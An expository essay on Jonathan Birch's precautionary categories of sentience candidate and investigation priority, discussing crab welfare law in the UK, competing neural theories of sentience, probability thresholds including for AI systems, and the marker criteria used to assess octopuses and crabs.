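# Sentience candidates and investigation priorities as categories of precaution

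## Why two categories instead of one question about sentience

"Sentience candidate" and "investigation priority" are two categories for beings whose capacity to suffer is uncertain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed both in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for deciding how to treat a crab, a fetus, an AI system, or a patient who has stopped responding after a brain injury. For a sentience candidate, there is already enough evidence to make discussing precautions worthwhile. An investigation priority lacks that evidence, but further study might supply it, and human activity affects the being in the meantime. Birch wants the two categories to replace the question "is it sentient?" in practical settings.

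Restaurants and home cooks commonly kill crabs by boiling them alive, which can take several minutes, although other methods exist. British rules on welfare at the time of killing forbid causing an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering. Campaigners wrote to the Welsh Government arguing that boiling crabs is therefore already unlawful, because the law now recognises them as sentient and the other methods make the suffering avoidable (UK Human Rights Blog, *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law*, 2026). This argument holds only if boiling causes crabs to suffer.

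After leaving the European Union, the UK government drafted a law requiring ministers to consider how their decisions affect animal welfare. It had to specify which animals the law covered before anyone could prove which animals are sentient. The first draft covered only vertebrates. The environment department, Defra, then commissioned a team under Birch to review the evidence on two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish) and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, crayfish, shrimps). The team went through more than three hundred studies and found the evidence messy and uneven, but still recommended covering both groups, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers them.

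Action on live boiling took longer. In its Animal Welfare Strategy for England of December 2025, Defra promised guidance on lawful ways to kill decapods and called live boiling "not an acceptable killing method". The shellfish industry's trade body, SAGB, reproduces the passage in its *crustacean welfare statement* (2026). The Independent's headline, *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms*, goes further than the passage, which promised guidance on rules that already apply. At the end of March 2026 the minister responsible told Parliament that the guidance was still being developed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026). Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* that the Welsh Government has also told campaigners it considers boiling unacceptable, and that an expert committee is to review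 how the whole UK supply chain treats decapods. While the decision was put off, cooks went on killing crabs by whatever method they already used.

### Sentience, intelligence and pain

Birch defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience. A creature has experience if there is something it is like to be that creature, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A child chasing a ball, unlike the ball, has a point of view on the chase that includes sounds, colours and bodily feelings. An experience is valenced if it feels good or bad to the one who has it. A creature whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient in this sense.

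People also use "sentience" far more loosely. In 2022 researchers grew a network of about a million neurons on an electrode array, connected it to the video game Pong, and reported in the journal *Neuron* that the network, DishBrain, exhibited sentience. They meant that it responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The network met that definition, since its play improved measurably within twenty minutes. But Birch objects that living cells in the body of a brain-dead person would probably pass the same test, and a definition that broad doesn't help us decide whom we might be hurting.

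Birch includes valence in the definition of sentience, as well as consciousness, because valence makes an experience matter ethically. He illustrates this with two imaginary drugs. One turns a severe pain into an equally intense pleasure, and the other leaves the pain just as bad but makes the patient drowsy. Almost everyone would want the first. Philosophers disagree about what valence is. Some take it to be a raw quality of the experience, others a way of representing something as good or bad for oneself, and others a kind of inner command to get more or less of the experience. But they all accept that valence exists, which is all the definition requires.

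Intelligence is distinct from sentience. It concerns reasoning, planning and problem-solving, and machines were already doing some of that in the 1950s without anyone supposing that they felt anything. A faithful computer emulation of a small animal's brain, by contrast, might conceivably feel something even if it was unimpressive at every task. Intelligence and sentience are linked in practice because, as Birch said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, clever animals have more ways of showing us that they are sentient. An octopus is easier to study than a snail because it has a much richer repertoire of behaviour. The snail's possible suffering is still no less important, at least on Birch's own ethical view, which he does not ask everyone to share.

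The distinction between pain and nociception causes the most trouble with crabs. Nociception is the detection of actual or potential tissue damage by specialised receptors. Pain is an experience, usually triggered by nociception, with a sensory side (a burn feels as though it is in the hand) and an affective side (it feels very bad). A nervous system could in principle detect damage and pull the limb away without any experience, so a crab that jerks back from heat shows nociception, but this does not by itself show pain.

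Some animals could also be sentient without feeling pain as we do. The little evidence there is on sharks suggests that they have nociceptors only in the head, but a shark wounded in the flank may still feel something. Birch speculates that the feeling might resemble the overwhelming sense of impending doom, with no location in the body, that people with sepsis sometimes describe. He therefore accepts evidence other than reactions to injury, such as sophisticated learning, attention and planning.

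### Why more research will not close the question

Birch accepts that science settles some questions conclusively, in the sense that continued denial becomes unreasonable. For example, DNA is a double helix, and governments need not consider the possibility that it is a single one. He does not expect the sentience of crabs to become a question of that kind, for reasons that have more to do with method than with any shortage of experiments.

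To show that a crab feels pain, an investigator has to show that its behaviour comes from experience and not from unconscious processing that would produce the same behaviour. This is difficult even in people, who can describe their experience. Psychologists have argued for decades over blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. Methods for distinguishing conscious from unconscious versions of feelings such as fear are even less developed. Researchers studying other mammals can draw on the similarity of their brains to ours, but they can't do this with crabs, so a critic can always reply that a different mechanism produces the same behaviour in crabs without any feeling. Credible theories of the brain basis of sentience range from ones that would restrict it to primates to ones that would extend it to insects, so the same data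 on crabs support different conclusions depending on the theory. More fundamentally, no amount of information about brain processes seems to explain why they feel like anything. Even if researchers resolved all of this, people would still disagree about what they owe to crabs.

Birch claims that nobody can yet see a path to conclusive evidence about sentience. This doesn't prove that the question is unanswerable, because a better theory could in principle open such a path. Some individual cases do get resolved, or nearly. Kate Bainbridge was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of the brain, and her doctors thought she was unconscious. When she recovered, she described by keyboard how frightening it had been to have her airway suctioned while no one explained what was happening. Testimony like hers leaves little room for doubt, but no crab will ever provide it, so the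 human cases are less encouraging about the animal ones than one might hope.

Waiting for better evidence is still sometimes right. Birch thinks health services should take their time over using AI to screen for cancer, because researchers can measure how accurate the software is and nothing forces an immediate choice. With crabs, researchers have no comparable way to measure sentience, and the decision about how to treat them can't be put off.

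The two possible mistakes also differ in seriousness. If we treat a sentient being as though it felt nothing, we may unintentionally do it terrible harm, whereas if we protect something that feels nothing, we waste money and effort and perhaps neglect a better cause. Birch holds that the second kind of error is often much less serious and easier to control. This is not always true. Research on brain tissue grown from human stem cells, for instance, may bring large medical benefits, and he does not want regulators to crack down on it indiscriminately. The asymmetry gives a reason to err on the side of caution but does not determine how far to go, so Birch adds that precautions must be proportionate to the risk.

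### Two definitions and a remainder

A yes-or-no question puts pressure on people to claim more than they know. When the Welsh Government came out against boiling, Neve quoted the founder of the Animal Law Foundation, the charity behind the letter, as saying that scientific consensus, including the London School of Economics review, confirmed that decapods are sentient and can feel pain. Birch, who led that review, writes that his team neither achieved certainty nor claimed to. The team could, however, defend a judgement about the state of the evidence and what it would be sensible to do in light of it. His categories make the official question one that this sort of judgement can answer.

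For a system to be a sentience candidate, there must be evidence that implies, in the wording of *The Edge of Sentience*, "a realistic possibility of sentience in S that it would be irresponsible to ignore" when setting policies that affect S, the system. Birch uses the word "system" so as not to presuppose an animal. A realistic possibility requires positive evidence, though the evidence need not show that sentience is likely. Being unable to rule sentience out is not enough, because at the present stage of theory nobody can rule it out for anything. "Irresponsible" is a value judgement, which Birch includes knowingly because someone has to decide when the evidence has become too substantial to set aside.

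The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions. For example, to say something useful about boiling crabs, a regulator needs some idea of what boiling does to them and whether stunning them first would make it better, not just a suspicion that crabs have feelings.

An investigation priority falls short of being a sentience candidate, but further investigation could plausibly lead to its recognition as one, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were. The requirement about human activity concerns the creature's circumstances, not its inner workings. A worm in an ocean trench that nobody disturbs might be as likely to be sentient as an insect larva on a farm, but only the larva would qualify. Birch considered widening the candidate category to include such poorly studied creatures but decided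 against it because he thought precautions without evidence would be guesswork. He calls instead for gathering the evidence urgently.

Birch classifies adult crabs as sentience candidates, spiders as investigation priorities, and people whose brains have died as neither. Fertilised eggs, single-celled organisms and disconnected spinal cords are also neither, because every theory with serious evidence behind it gives a crucial role to the forebrain, the midbrain, or something that works like one of them. Things can fall outside both categories for different reasons. A brain-dead patient does so because there is good evidence that nothing capable of feeling remains, while a worm that no human decision affects may do so for that reason alone.

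People can agree that an animal is a sentience candidate while disagreeing about theories of sentience. A neuroscientist who suspects that only mammals feel anything can still accept that crabs are sentience candidates, because this commits her only to the view that she might be wrong and that the evidence on the other side is respectable. It also makes sense to prioritize research on spiders even if that research cannot settle whether they are sentient, because it has a decent chance of settling whether they are sentience candidates.

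The ideas grew out of exchanges that began in 2017, when Birch first wrote about sentience and precaution and more than twenty commentators responded. He credits one of them, the philosopher Colin Klein, with pressing him to think harder about proportionality. Birch restated the scheme in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), an article in the journal *Animal Sentience*. There he describes the switch to the three-way question as pragmatic, because decisions cannot wait for the disagreement to end. The journal lists twenty-one commentaries on the article, which cover subjects including fetal sentience and the risk attitudes that should govern precaution. One, by Lori Marino, is titled *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*.

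The 2022 Act covers all decapods, as Birch's team had recommended. In *The Edge of Sentience*, though, Birch divides them. Crabs and lobsters belong to a suborder whose adults are sentience candidates, while the Dendrobranchiata, which include many farmed prawns, are only investigation priorities. The two positions are consistent, since legal protection and the strength of the evidence are different things. But they leave unexplained how much more evidence would make these prawns sentience candidates, who decides when there is enough, and what a prawn farmer would then have to do differently.

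## What separates a sentience candidate from an investigation priority

To count something as a sentience candidate, Birch requires evidence that shows a realistic possibility of sentience and is detailed enough to guide precautions. Whether there is a realistic possibility depends on which theories of sentience one considers, because an animal that may plausibly be sentient on one theory may have no chance of being sentient on another. Birch therefore lists the positions that he thinks all researchers should take seriously, even researchers who are convinced that only one of them is true.

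### Five positions on what sentience requires

The positions concern which brain mechanisms sentience requires. Birch labels them R1 to R5 and orders them from least to most inclusive.

According to R1, sentience requires mechanisms that only primates have, probably in the granular prefrontal cortex. This region at the front of the brain expanded greatly in primates and helps control deliberate action. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls holds such a theory, which ties experience to a sophisticated form of thought.

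On R2, sentience requires the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that only mammals have. Some theorists in this group think the large pyramidal neurons in the fifth layer are special. The physiologist John Eccles thought they were the most likely place for the mind to act on the brain, and Stuart Hameroff thinks they host a quantum process that gives rise to consciousness. Birds might not be sentient on R2, because the neurons in the corresponding part of their brains form clusters instead of layers.

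Under R3, mammals need a neocortex, but a different structure may do the same job in other animals. Several leading theories fit R3, including Stanislas Dehaene's global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Birds are the best example of such an animal, since their pallium seems to do much of what our neocortex does. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained carrion crows to move their heads into or out of an infrared beam to signal whether they had seen a faint image. Activity in one part of the pallium predicted the crows' answers. Birch admires the experiment but notes that the training took tens of thousands of trials, and that a person with that much practice could probably learn to "report" an image she had not consciously seen.

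On R4, even mammals can be sentient without a neocortex, because older structures beneath it, above all the midbrain, can produce at least a simple form of sentience, though only in vertebrates. R5 drops the restriction to vertebrates, so other brain structures could support sentience if they worked like a midbrain. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have defended a version of R5 for insects, in which a structure called the central complex may work this way.

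Much of the evidence on whether the cortex is necessary for sentience comes from rats, and it is inconclusive. Jaak Panksepp and Joseph LeDoux, two neuroscientists who studied emotion, agreed that a circuit involving the amygdala makes a frightened rat freeze and its heart race. Panksepp thought that circuits like this one generate the feeling of fear by themselves, citing experiments in which stimulating them directly set off strong, coherent behaviour. LeDoux thinks the circuits could control the behaviour without any feeling, which would arise only when the cortex represents what they are doing. The observed behaviour is consistent with both explanations. Researchers have also tested whether people can have unfelt emotions by showing them images too briefly to notice, but it is hard to be sure either that the images went unseen or that the emotions went unfelt.

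For Birch, a being can become a candidate on the strength of any one of the five positions, so nobody has to choose among them or average them. A trout has no neocortex, so it could not be sentient on R1 or R2, but it has a midbrain, and for Birch this is enough because R4 is a realistic possibility. Invertebrates have neither structure, so an assessor has to ask whether some other part of the brain has a similar function, which both R3 and R5 allow. The ordering of the positions is therefore less tidy than it first appears, because an octopus with a brain region that performed the functions of a neocortex could be sentient on R3, whereas R4 excludes every invertebrate.

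### Views outside the range

Birch excludes some views as too narrow, including the view that sentience requires language. People who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often vividly describe, once they recover, what they experienced without it. He also excludes the view that sentience requires a well-developed prefrontal cortex, which infants do not have.

At the other end, he excludes the views that a spinal cord could feel something on its own, or that living tissue of any kind could. People born without a cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain, have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. This is evidence against the cerebellum being the seat of consciousness, a view that might have seemed reasonable from neuron counts alone, since it has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion.

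The excluded views could still be true. Birch compares his standard to the old idea of moral certainty, which means enough confidence to set a view aside when making a grave decision. Doctors rely on something like it when they remove organs from a brain-dead donor whose spinal cord still works, and courts do not entertain the argument that the donor's living tissue might feel something.

The most inclusive views in the range mostly determine which beings are sentience candidates. If Birch added the view that sentience requires language, crabs would still be candidates because R5 would still be on the list. But he would have to consider plants and bacteria too if he added biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious.

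### Whether researchers agree on the range

Birch calls the range a scientific meta-consensus. He takes the idea from political theory, where opponents who cannot agree on a policy may still agree on which policies are reasonable. He proposes that researchers who disagree about which of the five positions is true can likewise agree that all five deserve attention. His argument rests on where published theories fall along the scale and on what researchers should be able to accept, so it does not show that they do accept it.

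The title of Daniel West's 2026 commentary on Birch's précis, *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, states the obvious objection that there may be no such agreement. A neuroscientist who is convinced of R1, for example, might regard R5 as no better supported than sentience in plants. She would then disagree with Birch about the range itself, so telling her that she need only accept the range would not resolve the dispute.

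Birch could reply that a government writing a slaughter law needs some list of views to take into account, even if some neuroscientists would reject it. In an answer to other critics, *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, Birch (2025) describes his book as being about what to do when a decision forces us to draw a "pragmatic line" between the sentient and the non-sentient. His definition of a sentience candidate requires only a realistic possibility of sentience and doesn't mention a consensus. The categories could therefore survive if the meta-consensus turned out to be one well-informed philosopher's account of the field. They would lose some authority, though, because an industry facing new rules could reasonably ask why regulators had used his account and not another.

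Farhan Lakhany, in the 2026 commentary *Walking the Tightrope*, argues that Birch cannot both guide action and stay neutral between theories. Birch counts biopsychism among the views that reasonable people may hold, yet his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms. If he accepted whatever a biopsychist counts as evidence, every living thing would be a candidate and the category could not guide action. If he insists on scientific evidence, Lakhany argues, he makes the kind of theoretical commitment he promised to avoid.

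Birch answers that biopsychists can accept the range as a fair summary of what present evidence supports, while hoping that new evidence will widen it. This should satisfy a biopsychist who regards her view as a hypothesis, but it will not satisfy one who thinks that being alive is itself evidence of consciousness. Lakhany seems right that Birch takes a side here, at least on what counts as evidence. But hospitals take the same side whenever they remove organs from brain-dead donors, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a usable rule without doing so.

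### Between possible and probable

A bar of "cannot be ruled out" would cover everything and make decisions harder. Many theories have a very small chance of being true, and they imply different courses of action. A committee that had to weigh all of them would have little time left to consider animals such as crabs.

A higher bar would require that sentience be more likely than not. Someone who thinks R2 is probably true would conclude that birds probably feel nothing, so a rule that protected only probably sentient beings would let her boil a chicken alive. Birch takes it as obvious that this would be wrong. He thinks people are reckless if they know of a realistic possibility that they are causing suffering and refuse to consider reducing it, and negligent if they never look at the evidence. Neither can use the animal's probable lack of sentience as an excuse.

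Birch can set a fairly low bar because crossing it only starts a discussion of precautions and does not ban anything by itself. The strength of the evidence still matters in that discussion. If the evidence is credible but thin, Birch wants expert advisers to say so, in phrases such as "low confidence", and he wants whoever chooses the precautions to take that into account.

A low bar still produces false positives, where people take precautions for beings that feel nothing. *Defending and refining the Birch et al 2021 precautionary framework* is a discussion paper on the eight criteria that Birch's team used for invertebrates. It offers a new argument for having a threshold but also proposes revisions to reduce false positives. One can therefore accept the case for precaution and still think that the team's criteria are too lenient.

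### Two ways of falling short

Plentiful evidence about an animal can still give little reason to suspect that it is sentient. Suppose researchers have studied a farmed worm for years and know which temperatures and chemicals injure it, but their experiments have shown little more than reflexes. If better experiments could plausibly give more reason to suspect sentience, the worm is an investigation priority, because farming affects it and its sentience remains doubtful.

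If a fishery started catching a deep-water crustacean that nobody had studied, its resemblance to crabs might suggest that it feels something. But no one would know how badly handling or pressure changes affect it, or whether stunning equipment built for crabs would work on it. The animal would be an investigation priority because people would know too little about it to design precautions, even though nothing known about it counted against sentience.

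The crustacean might well be more likely to be sentient than some animals that are already candidates. The categories don't rank beings by probability of sentience alone, because they also depend on how much people have found out about a being and whether human activity affects it.

| Evidence of sentience | Enough detail to guide precautions? | Affected by human activity? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
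| Supports a realistic possibility (an adult crab) | Yes | Yes | Sentience candidate |
| Weak or mixed, but further study could change this (the imaginary farmed worm) | Perhaps | Yes | Investigation priority: doubtful |
| Little or none either way, or only a resemblance to a candidate (the imaginary crustacean) | No | Yes | Investigation priority: unstudied |
| Little or none either way (a worm in an undisturbed ocean trench) | No | No | Neither |
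| Good evidence that nothing capable of feeling remains (a brain-dead patient) | Does not arise | Yes | Neither |

The trench worm could become an investigation priority without anyone learning anything new about it. If a company began mining the trench, human activity would affect the worm, and it would qualify as long as further study could plausibly make it a candidate. Birch doesn't specify how plausible this must be. For almost any animal with a brain, somebody could imagine a series of experiments that would make it a candidate, so the lower boundary of the category is even vaguer than the upper one.

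### Putting a number on the bar

In 2023, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued that we should give a being at least some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. Sebo has defended low thresholds by arguing that a drunk driver ought to take into account even a one in a thousand chance of killing someone. Sebo and Long's threshold is for consciousness, so a being that just reaches it may have an even smaller chance of being sentient in Birch's sense.

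Assigning probabilities has advantages. If an official puts a crab's chance of consciousness at 2 per cent, other people can ask how she arrived at the figure and apply the same threshold to a fetus or a computer. Probabilities also help unstudied animals, because someone who gives the imaginary crustacean a one in ten chance of being conscious owes it some consideration even before anyone knows enough to design a precaution.

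The difficulty lies in getting the number. One way is to take each theory in turn, multiply the probability that it is true by the probability that the being is conscious if it is true, and add up the results:

P(conscious) = Σ P(theory) × P(conscious, given the theory)

Suppose that R5 is the only position on which a mite has any chance of being sentient. One researcher gives R5 a 10 per cent chance of being true and the mite's brain a 20 per cent chance of containing the right kind of mechanism. She arrives at 2 per cent, twenty times the threshold. Her colleague puts the two figures at 1 per cent and 5 per cent, and arrives at 0.05 per cent, half the threshold. No experiment has shown which of them is right. Anyone who gives biopsychism even a 1 per cent chance would have to extend consideration to every bacterium, since on that view all bacteria are conscious. Birch avoids this result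 by setting biopsychism aside before any weighing begins.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attempt to do this sort of calculation properly. The model combines "stances", which are rules for judging from a system's features whether it is conscious. Its developers acknowledge that the result reflects present theories and that the correct view may be one nobody has thought of yet. They suggest that broad stances, such as judging systems by their similarity to living animals, can stand in for some of the missing theories. Birch's range could also omit the correct view, although he expects the basic disagreement about the prefrontal cortex, the rest of the cortex and the midbrain to outlast today's theories.

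A bar set in words can also be misread. Since 2018, British officials have used a standard scale that assigns phrases to ranges of probability, with "realistic possibility" starting at 40 per cent. Birch thinks this is unwarranted, but an official who read his definition with the scale in mind could set the bar far higher than he intends. He does want experts to use some agreed scale, though not this one, when they advise the public. He accepts the use of numbers but objects to letting them settle the decision.

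Vague wording also helps people to agree. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic. Birch co-wrote the report with the two philosophers who proposed the one in a thousand figure. People can agree on the report's claim even if some of them would put the chance at 1 per cent and others at 30.

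A being that meets Birch's bar for a sentience candidate is owed a discussion of proportionate precautions, which need not involve multiplying its probability of sentience by the number of beings affected. There are so many insects that, with this multiplication, even a small chance of sentience could imply an enormous expected amount of suffering. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of books by Birch, Sebo and Webb Keane, discusses the possibility that the well-being of vast numbers of insects might then be our highest ethical priority.

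Another option is to have several thresholds. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, cites Sebo and Long's figure but grades the evidence about AI systems in words. Her scheme has three thresholds on each of five dimensions, which include consciousness, valence and agency. For valence, developers whose system reaches the first threshold should avoid triggering aversive signals gratuitously. At the second they should monitor its welfare systematically, and at the third they need a strong justification for any use that compromises its welfare. A small change in the evidence then no longer takes developers from no precautions to all of them. The drawback is that there are fifteen thresholds to argue over, and someone still has to decide when the evidence of valence has gone from "possible" to "credible". Birch keeps a single threshold and leaves the grading to the later choice of precautions.

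### Deep uncertainty

In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) argues that no threshold, verbal or numerical, will work for AI. He treats Birch's phrase "irresponsible to ignore" as a probability threshold without a number. Any estimate of a machine's chance of being sentient has a wide margin of error, because researchers disagree about which markers matter, how to weigh them, and whether they apply to machines. If that margin spans the threshold, nobody can say with confidence whether precautions are due. McClelland does not expect better tests to help much, because he traces the problem to the lack of any explanation of why physical processes give rise to experience.

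Birch can reply that his bar concerns the state of the evidence, which people can examine, and that an imprecise bar can still settle clear cases. A brain-dead patient falls below it and an animal with a working midbrain falls above it, even though nobody can give an exact probability of sentience for either. This reply is good for vertebrates but weaker for machines, because all five positions are about brains, and people who disagree about whether a marker means anything in a computer will also disagree about the state of the evidence.

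McClelland proposes asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks see colour. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they do not experience colour even if we don't know whether they experience anything. Likewise, a machine with no states that would feel good or bad is not sentient, whether or not it is conscious. Researchers may also disagree about whether a machine has such states, but McClelland thinks ordinary research can reduce that disagreement.

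He concedes that the question is more useful for ruling beings out than for ruling them in. If a machine has such states, anyone deciding on precautions must either protect it regardless, which may require great sacrifices, or go back to asking how likely it is to be conscious. He therefore recommends that developers avoid building machines with such states. Regulators don't have that option with animals such as crabs, which already exist, so they still have to decide when the evidence is good enough.

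## How markers of sentience are weighed

A marker is an observable neural or behavioural trait whose presence makes it more likely that an animal is sentient. No single marker is conclusive, so anyone assessing an animal has to decide which markers to look for, how many to require, and how far to trust the experiments behind them. The first rule Birch proposed for this required only one marker.

### One indicator in one species

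Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, proposed that lawmakers treat a whole order of animals as sentient once experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. An order is a group of related species, such as the roughly 300 species of octopus.

His main example was a study of hermit crabs, which live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some to others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells and found that those in preferred shells were less likely to leave. The crabs behaved as though they were weighing the shock against the value of the shell, which researchers call a motivational trade-off. Under the 2017 rule, this was enough to extend animal protection law to about 15,000 species of decapod.

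Birch relaxed the evidence requirement only for the step from indicator to protection, and the experiments themselves still had to meet normal scientific standards. In *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), his reply to commentators, he declined to accept anecdotes as evidence. Heather Browning had pointed out that scientists came to accept some behaviours, such as imitation in orangutans, because of repeated anecdotal observations. Birch replied that in a dispute over legislation each side would doubt the other's witnesses. He also accepted that Elwood's results would fall short under a much stricter test of statistical significance, and that the work would then need repeating with more crabs.

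In Birch's account, an indicator of sentience is credible if it shows that the animal's brain combines information about injury with information about its other needs, allowing the animal to respond flexibly. A hermit crab's trade-off between avoiding harm and satisfying another need meets this standard. Nociceptors alone do not, because their signals might only trigger a reflex.

Several commentators still thought one indicator was too few, and Culum Brown and Jon Mallatt asked for two. They had some reason to worry about depending on a single line of evidence. Experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s seemed to show that opiates relieved pain in crabs, and a European expert panel relied on these experiments when it recommended protecting decapods. Stuart Barr and Elwood later failed to find the effect in another species of crab, and suggested that the drugs had merely left the earlier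 crabs temporarily unable to move.

Birch conceded that where researchers have found one indicator but not two, governments might urgently fund further research and review the case soon afterwards, with a presumption in favour of protection if nothing new was found. This is close to what he now calls an investigation priority, except that investigation priorities carry no such presumption.

### Two lists of criteria

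The 2017 rule needed an agreed list of credible indicators, which Birch left to animal sentience researchers to compile. One list he pointed to came from a working party of Britain's Institute of Medical Ethics, whose report Jane Smith and Kenneth Boyd edited in 1991. The list had seven criteria for judging whether an animal feels pain. Three concerned anatomy: receptors for harmful stimuli, higher brain centres (especially a structure analogous to the human cerebral cortex), and nervous pathways connecting the two. The fourth was the presence of opioid receptors in the nervous system. The other three were that painkillers change the animal's responses, that it responds to harmful stimuli so as to avoid or limit damage, as a person would, and that it learns to avoid such stimuli.

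Some of these criteria are too easy to meet. An animal can limit damage to its body by reflex, without feeling anything. Opioid receptors are weak evidence of sentience unless the opioid system also influences learning and decisions, as Birch noted in 2017. The emphasis on something like a cortex is too strict, since it could count against an animal whose brain does the same work with a different structure.

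Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) replaced this list with eight criteria in their report for Defra, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. They dropped opioid receptors as a separate item, required self-protection to be flexible, and added motivational trade-offs and the valuing of painkillers. The last two columns below give their confidence that octopuses and true crabs (excluding hermit crabs) meet each criterion.

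| Criterion | What it adds to the case | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | The animal can detect damage, though an animal that feels nothing could easily do so too | Very high | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Part of the brain brings together information from different sources | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Connections between nociceptors and those regions | Signals of damage can reach the parts of the brain that combine information | High | Low |
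| 4. Responses affected by possible anaesthetics or painkillers | A drug that relieves pain in people also changes the animal's reaction to harm | High | Very high |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | The animal balances a threat against a chance of reward | Medium | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | The animal tends or guards an injury in a way that goes beyond reflex | Very high | Very high |
| 7. Associative learning | The animal learns what predicts or prevents harm, and does not merely get used to a stimulus or grow more sensitive to it | Very high | High |
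| 8. Valuing painkillers when injured | The animal seeks out the drug, or the place where it received it, when it is hurt | High | Very low |

### From confidence to a verdict

The team's confidence levels describe the evidence for each criterion. "Very high" means that plenty of good evidence leaves no reasonable doubt about whether the animal meets the criterion. "High" means that the team was convinced but some reasonable doubt remained. For example, the team had high confidence that crabs have nociceptors, yet a few months later two of its members, Browning and Birch, wrote in *Animal sentience* (2022) that nobody had conclusively established this. "Medium" reflects concerns about how reliable the evidence is, "low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" or "no confidence" means that the evidence is seriously inadequate or missing.

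A low rating is not a finding against the animal. The team never had high confidence that any group failed a criterion. It attributed this partly to the choice of animals, which were reviewed because they already seemed plausible candidates, and thought that jellyfish might well have failed. An updated version of the cephalopod review, by Schnell et al., reports the same pattern, with nautiluses meeting only one of the eight criteria because hardly anyone has studied them.

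The team counted how many criteria each animal met with high or very high confidence. Seven or more counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or more as strong evidence, and three or more as substantial evidence. Octopuses scored seven, true crabs five, and squid and cuttlefish four. Hermit crabs and their relatives scored three, as did the group that includes lobsters and crayfish. In the foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton also listed caridean shrimps among the animals with substantial evidence, but they scored only two in the team's ratings.

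None of these numbers was a threshold for legal protection. Birch's team recommended protecting every decapod and cephalopod, including groups that met only one or two of the eight criteria, although *Defending and refining the Birch et al 2021 precautionary framework* treats the framework as requiring five. Birch's later definition of a sentience candidate doesn't specify a number of criteria either.

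Counting markers gives rather different results from the 2017 rule. Under that rule, Elwood and Appel's work on hermit crabs was enough by itself to include all decapods. In 2021 the team had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make motivational trade-offs, so the same evidence added nothing to the crabs' score. The crabs scored three, for nociceptors, integrative brain regions and flexible self-protection.

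Counting also treats the criteria as equally important, although the team acknowledged that nociceptors alone prove little. Clayton suggested in the foreword that seeking painkillers when injured would be convincing on its own, but that simple associative learning might occur without sentience. A year later, several members of the team restated the framework in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022). In response, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine examined how the criteria depend on one another and which matter most in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience* (2022). This dependence affects the score, because an animal with connections between its nociceptors and its integrative brain regions must have both nociceptors and those regions. It therefore meets three criteria, enough for "substantial evidence" of sentience, on anatomy alone.

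### Crook's octopus experiment

The evidence that octopuses value painkillers comes mainly from an experiment that the neurobiologist Robyn Crook published in 2021. She let each octopus explore a box with three visually distinct chambers and recorded which one it preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, under the skin of one arm and shut the animal in its preferred chamber. Other octopuses went through the same procedure with harmless saline. Each group had seven or eight animals.

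When Crook let the octopuses choose again, those given acid avoided the chamber they had originally liked. The saline group showed no such change, so handling and confinement could not explain the result.

Crook also injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into octopuses that had received acid, and kept them in a chamber they had not originally favoured. They later preferred that chamber. Octopuses given lidocaine without acid developed no preference for the place where they received it. This comparison matters because an animal might like a drug for reasons unrelated to pain. In 2017, one of Birch's commentators had suggested that animals giving themselves painkillers might just be addicted, and Birch had replied that researchers should require the behaviour to depend on injury.

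The octopuses injected with acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks, and recordings showed prolonged activity in the nerves of the arm. Lidocaine stopped both the grooming and the nerve activity. The octopuses' later choices cannot have been reflexes to the injection, because they depended on memory of places.

None of this rules out an unconscious process that marks one chamber as bad and another as good. The groups were also small, and all the animals came from one species in one laboratory. The experiment still bears on four of the eight criteria: drug effects, wound-directed behaviour, learning and the valuing of painkillers. Clayton wondered whether criteria such as the fourth and the eighth, which both concern painkillers, tend to be met together. If they are, meeting both is weaker evidence of sentience than meeting two independent criteria would be.

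### Why one theory can be enough

Researchers who hold different theories of sentience will disagree about whether Crook's results are evidence of sentience. Someone convinced that only mammals can be sentient will give them no weight. But the results can still raise the overall probability of sentience assigned by someone who is unsure which theory is correct.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an assessor gives one theory a probability of 0.2. On that theory, an animal has a 0.3 chance of being sentient before anyone looks for a certain marker, and a 0.6 chance once they have found it. All the other theories she considers give the animal no chance either way. Her overall probability then doubles:

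Before: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

After: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The calculation assumes that finding the marker doesn't change her confidence in the theories. This is correct only if the marker was equally likely under this theory and the others. If it was more likely under this theory, she should also raise the theory's probability above 0.2, and the total would exceed 0.12.

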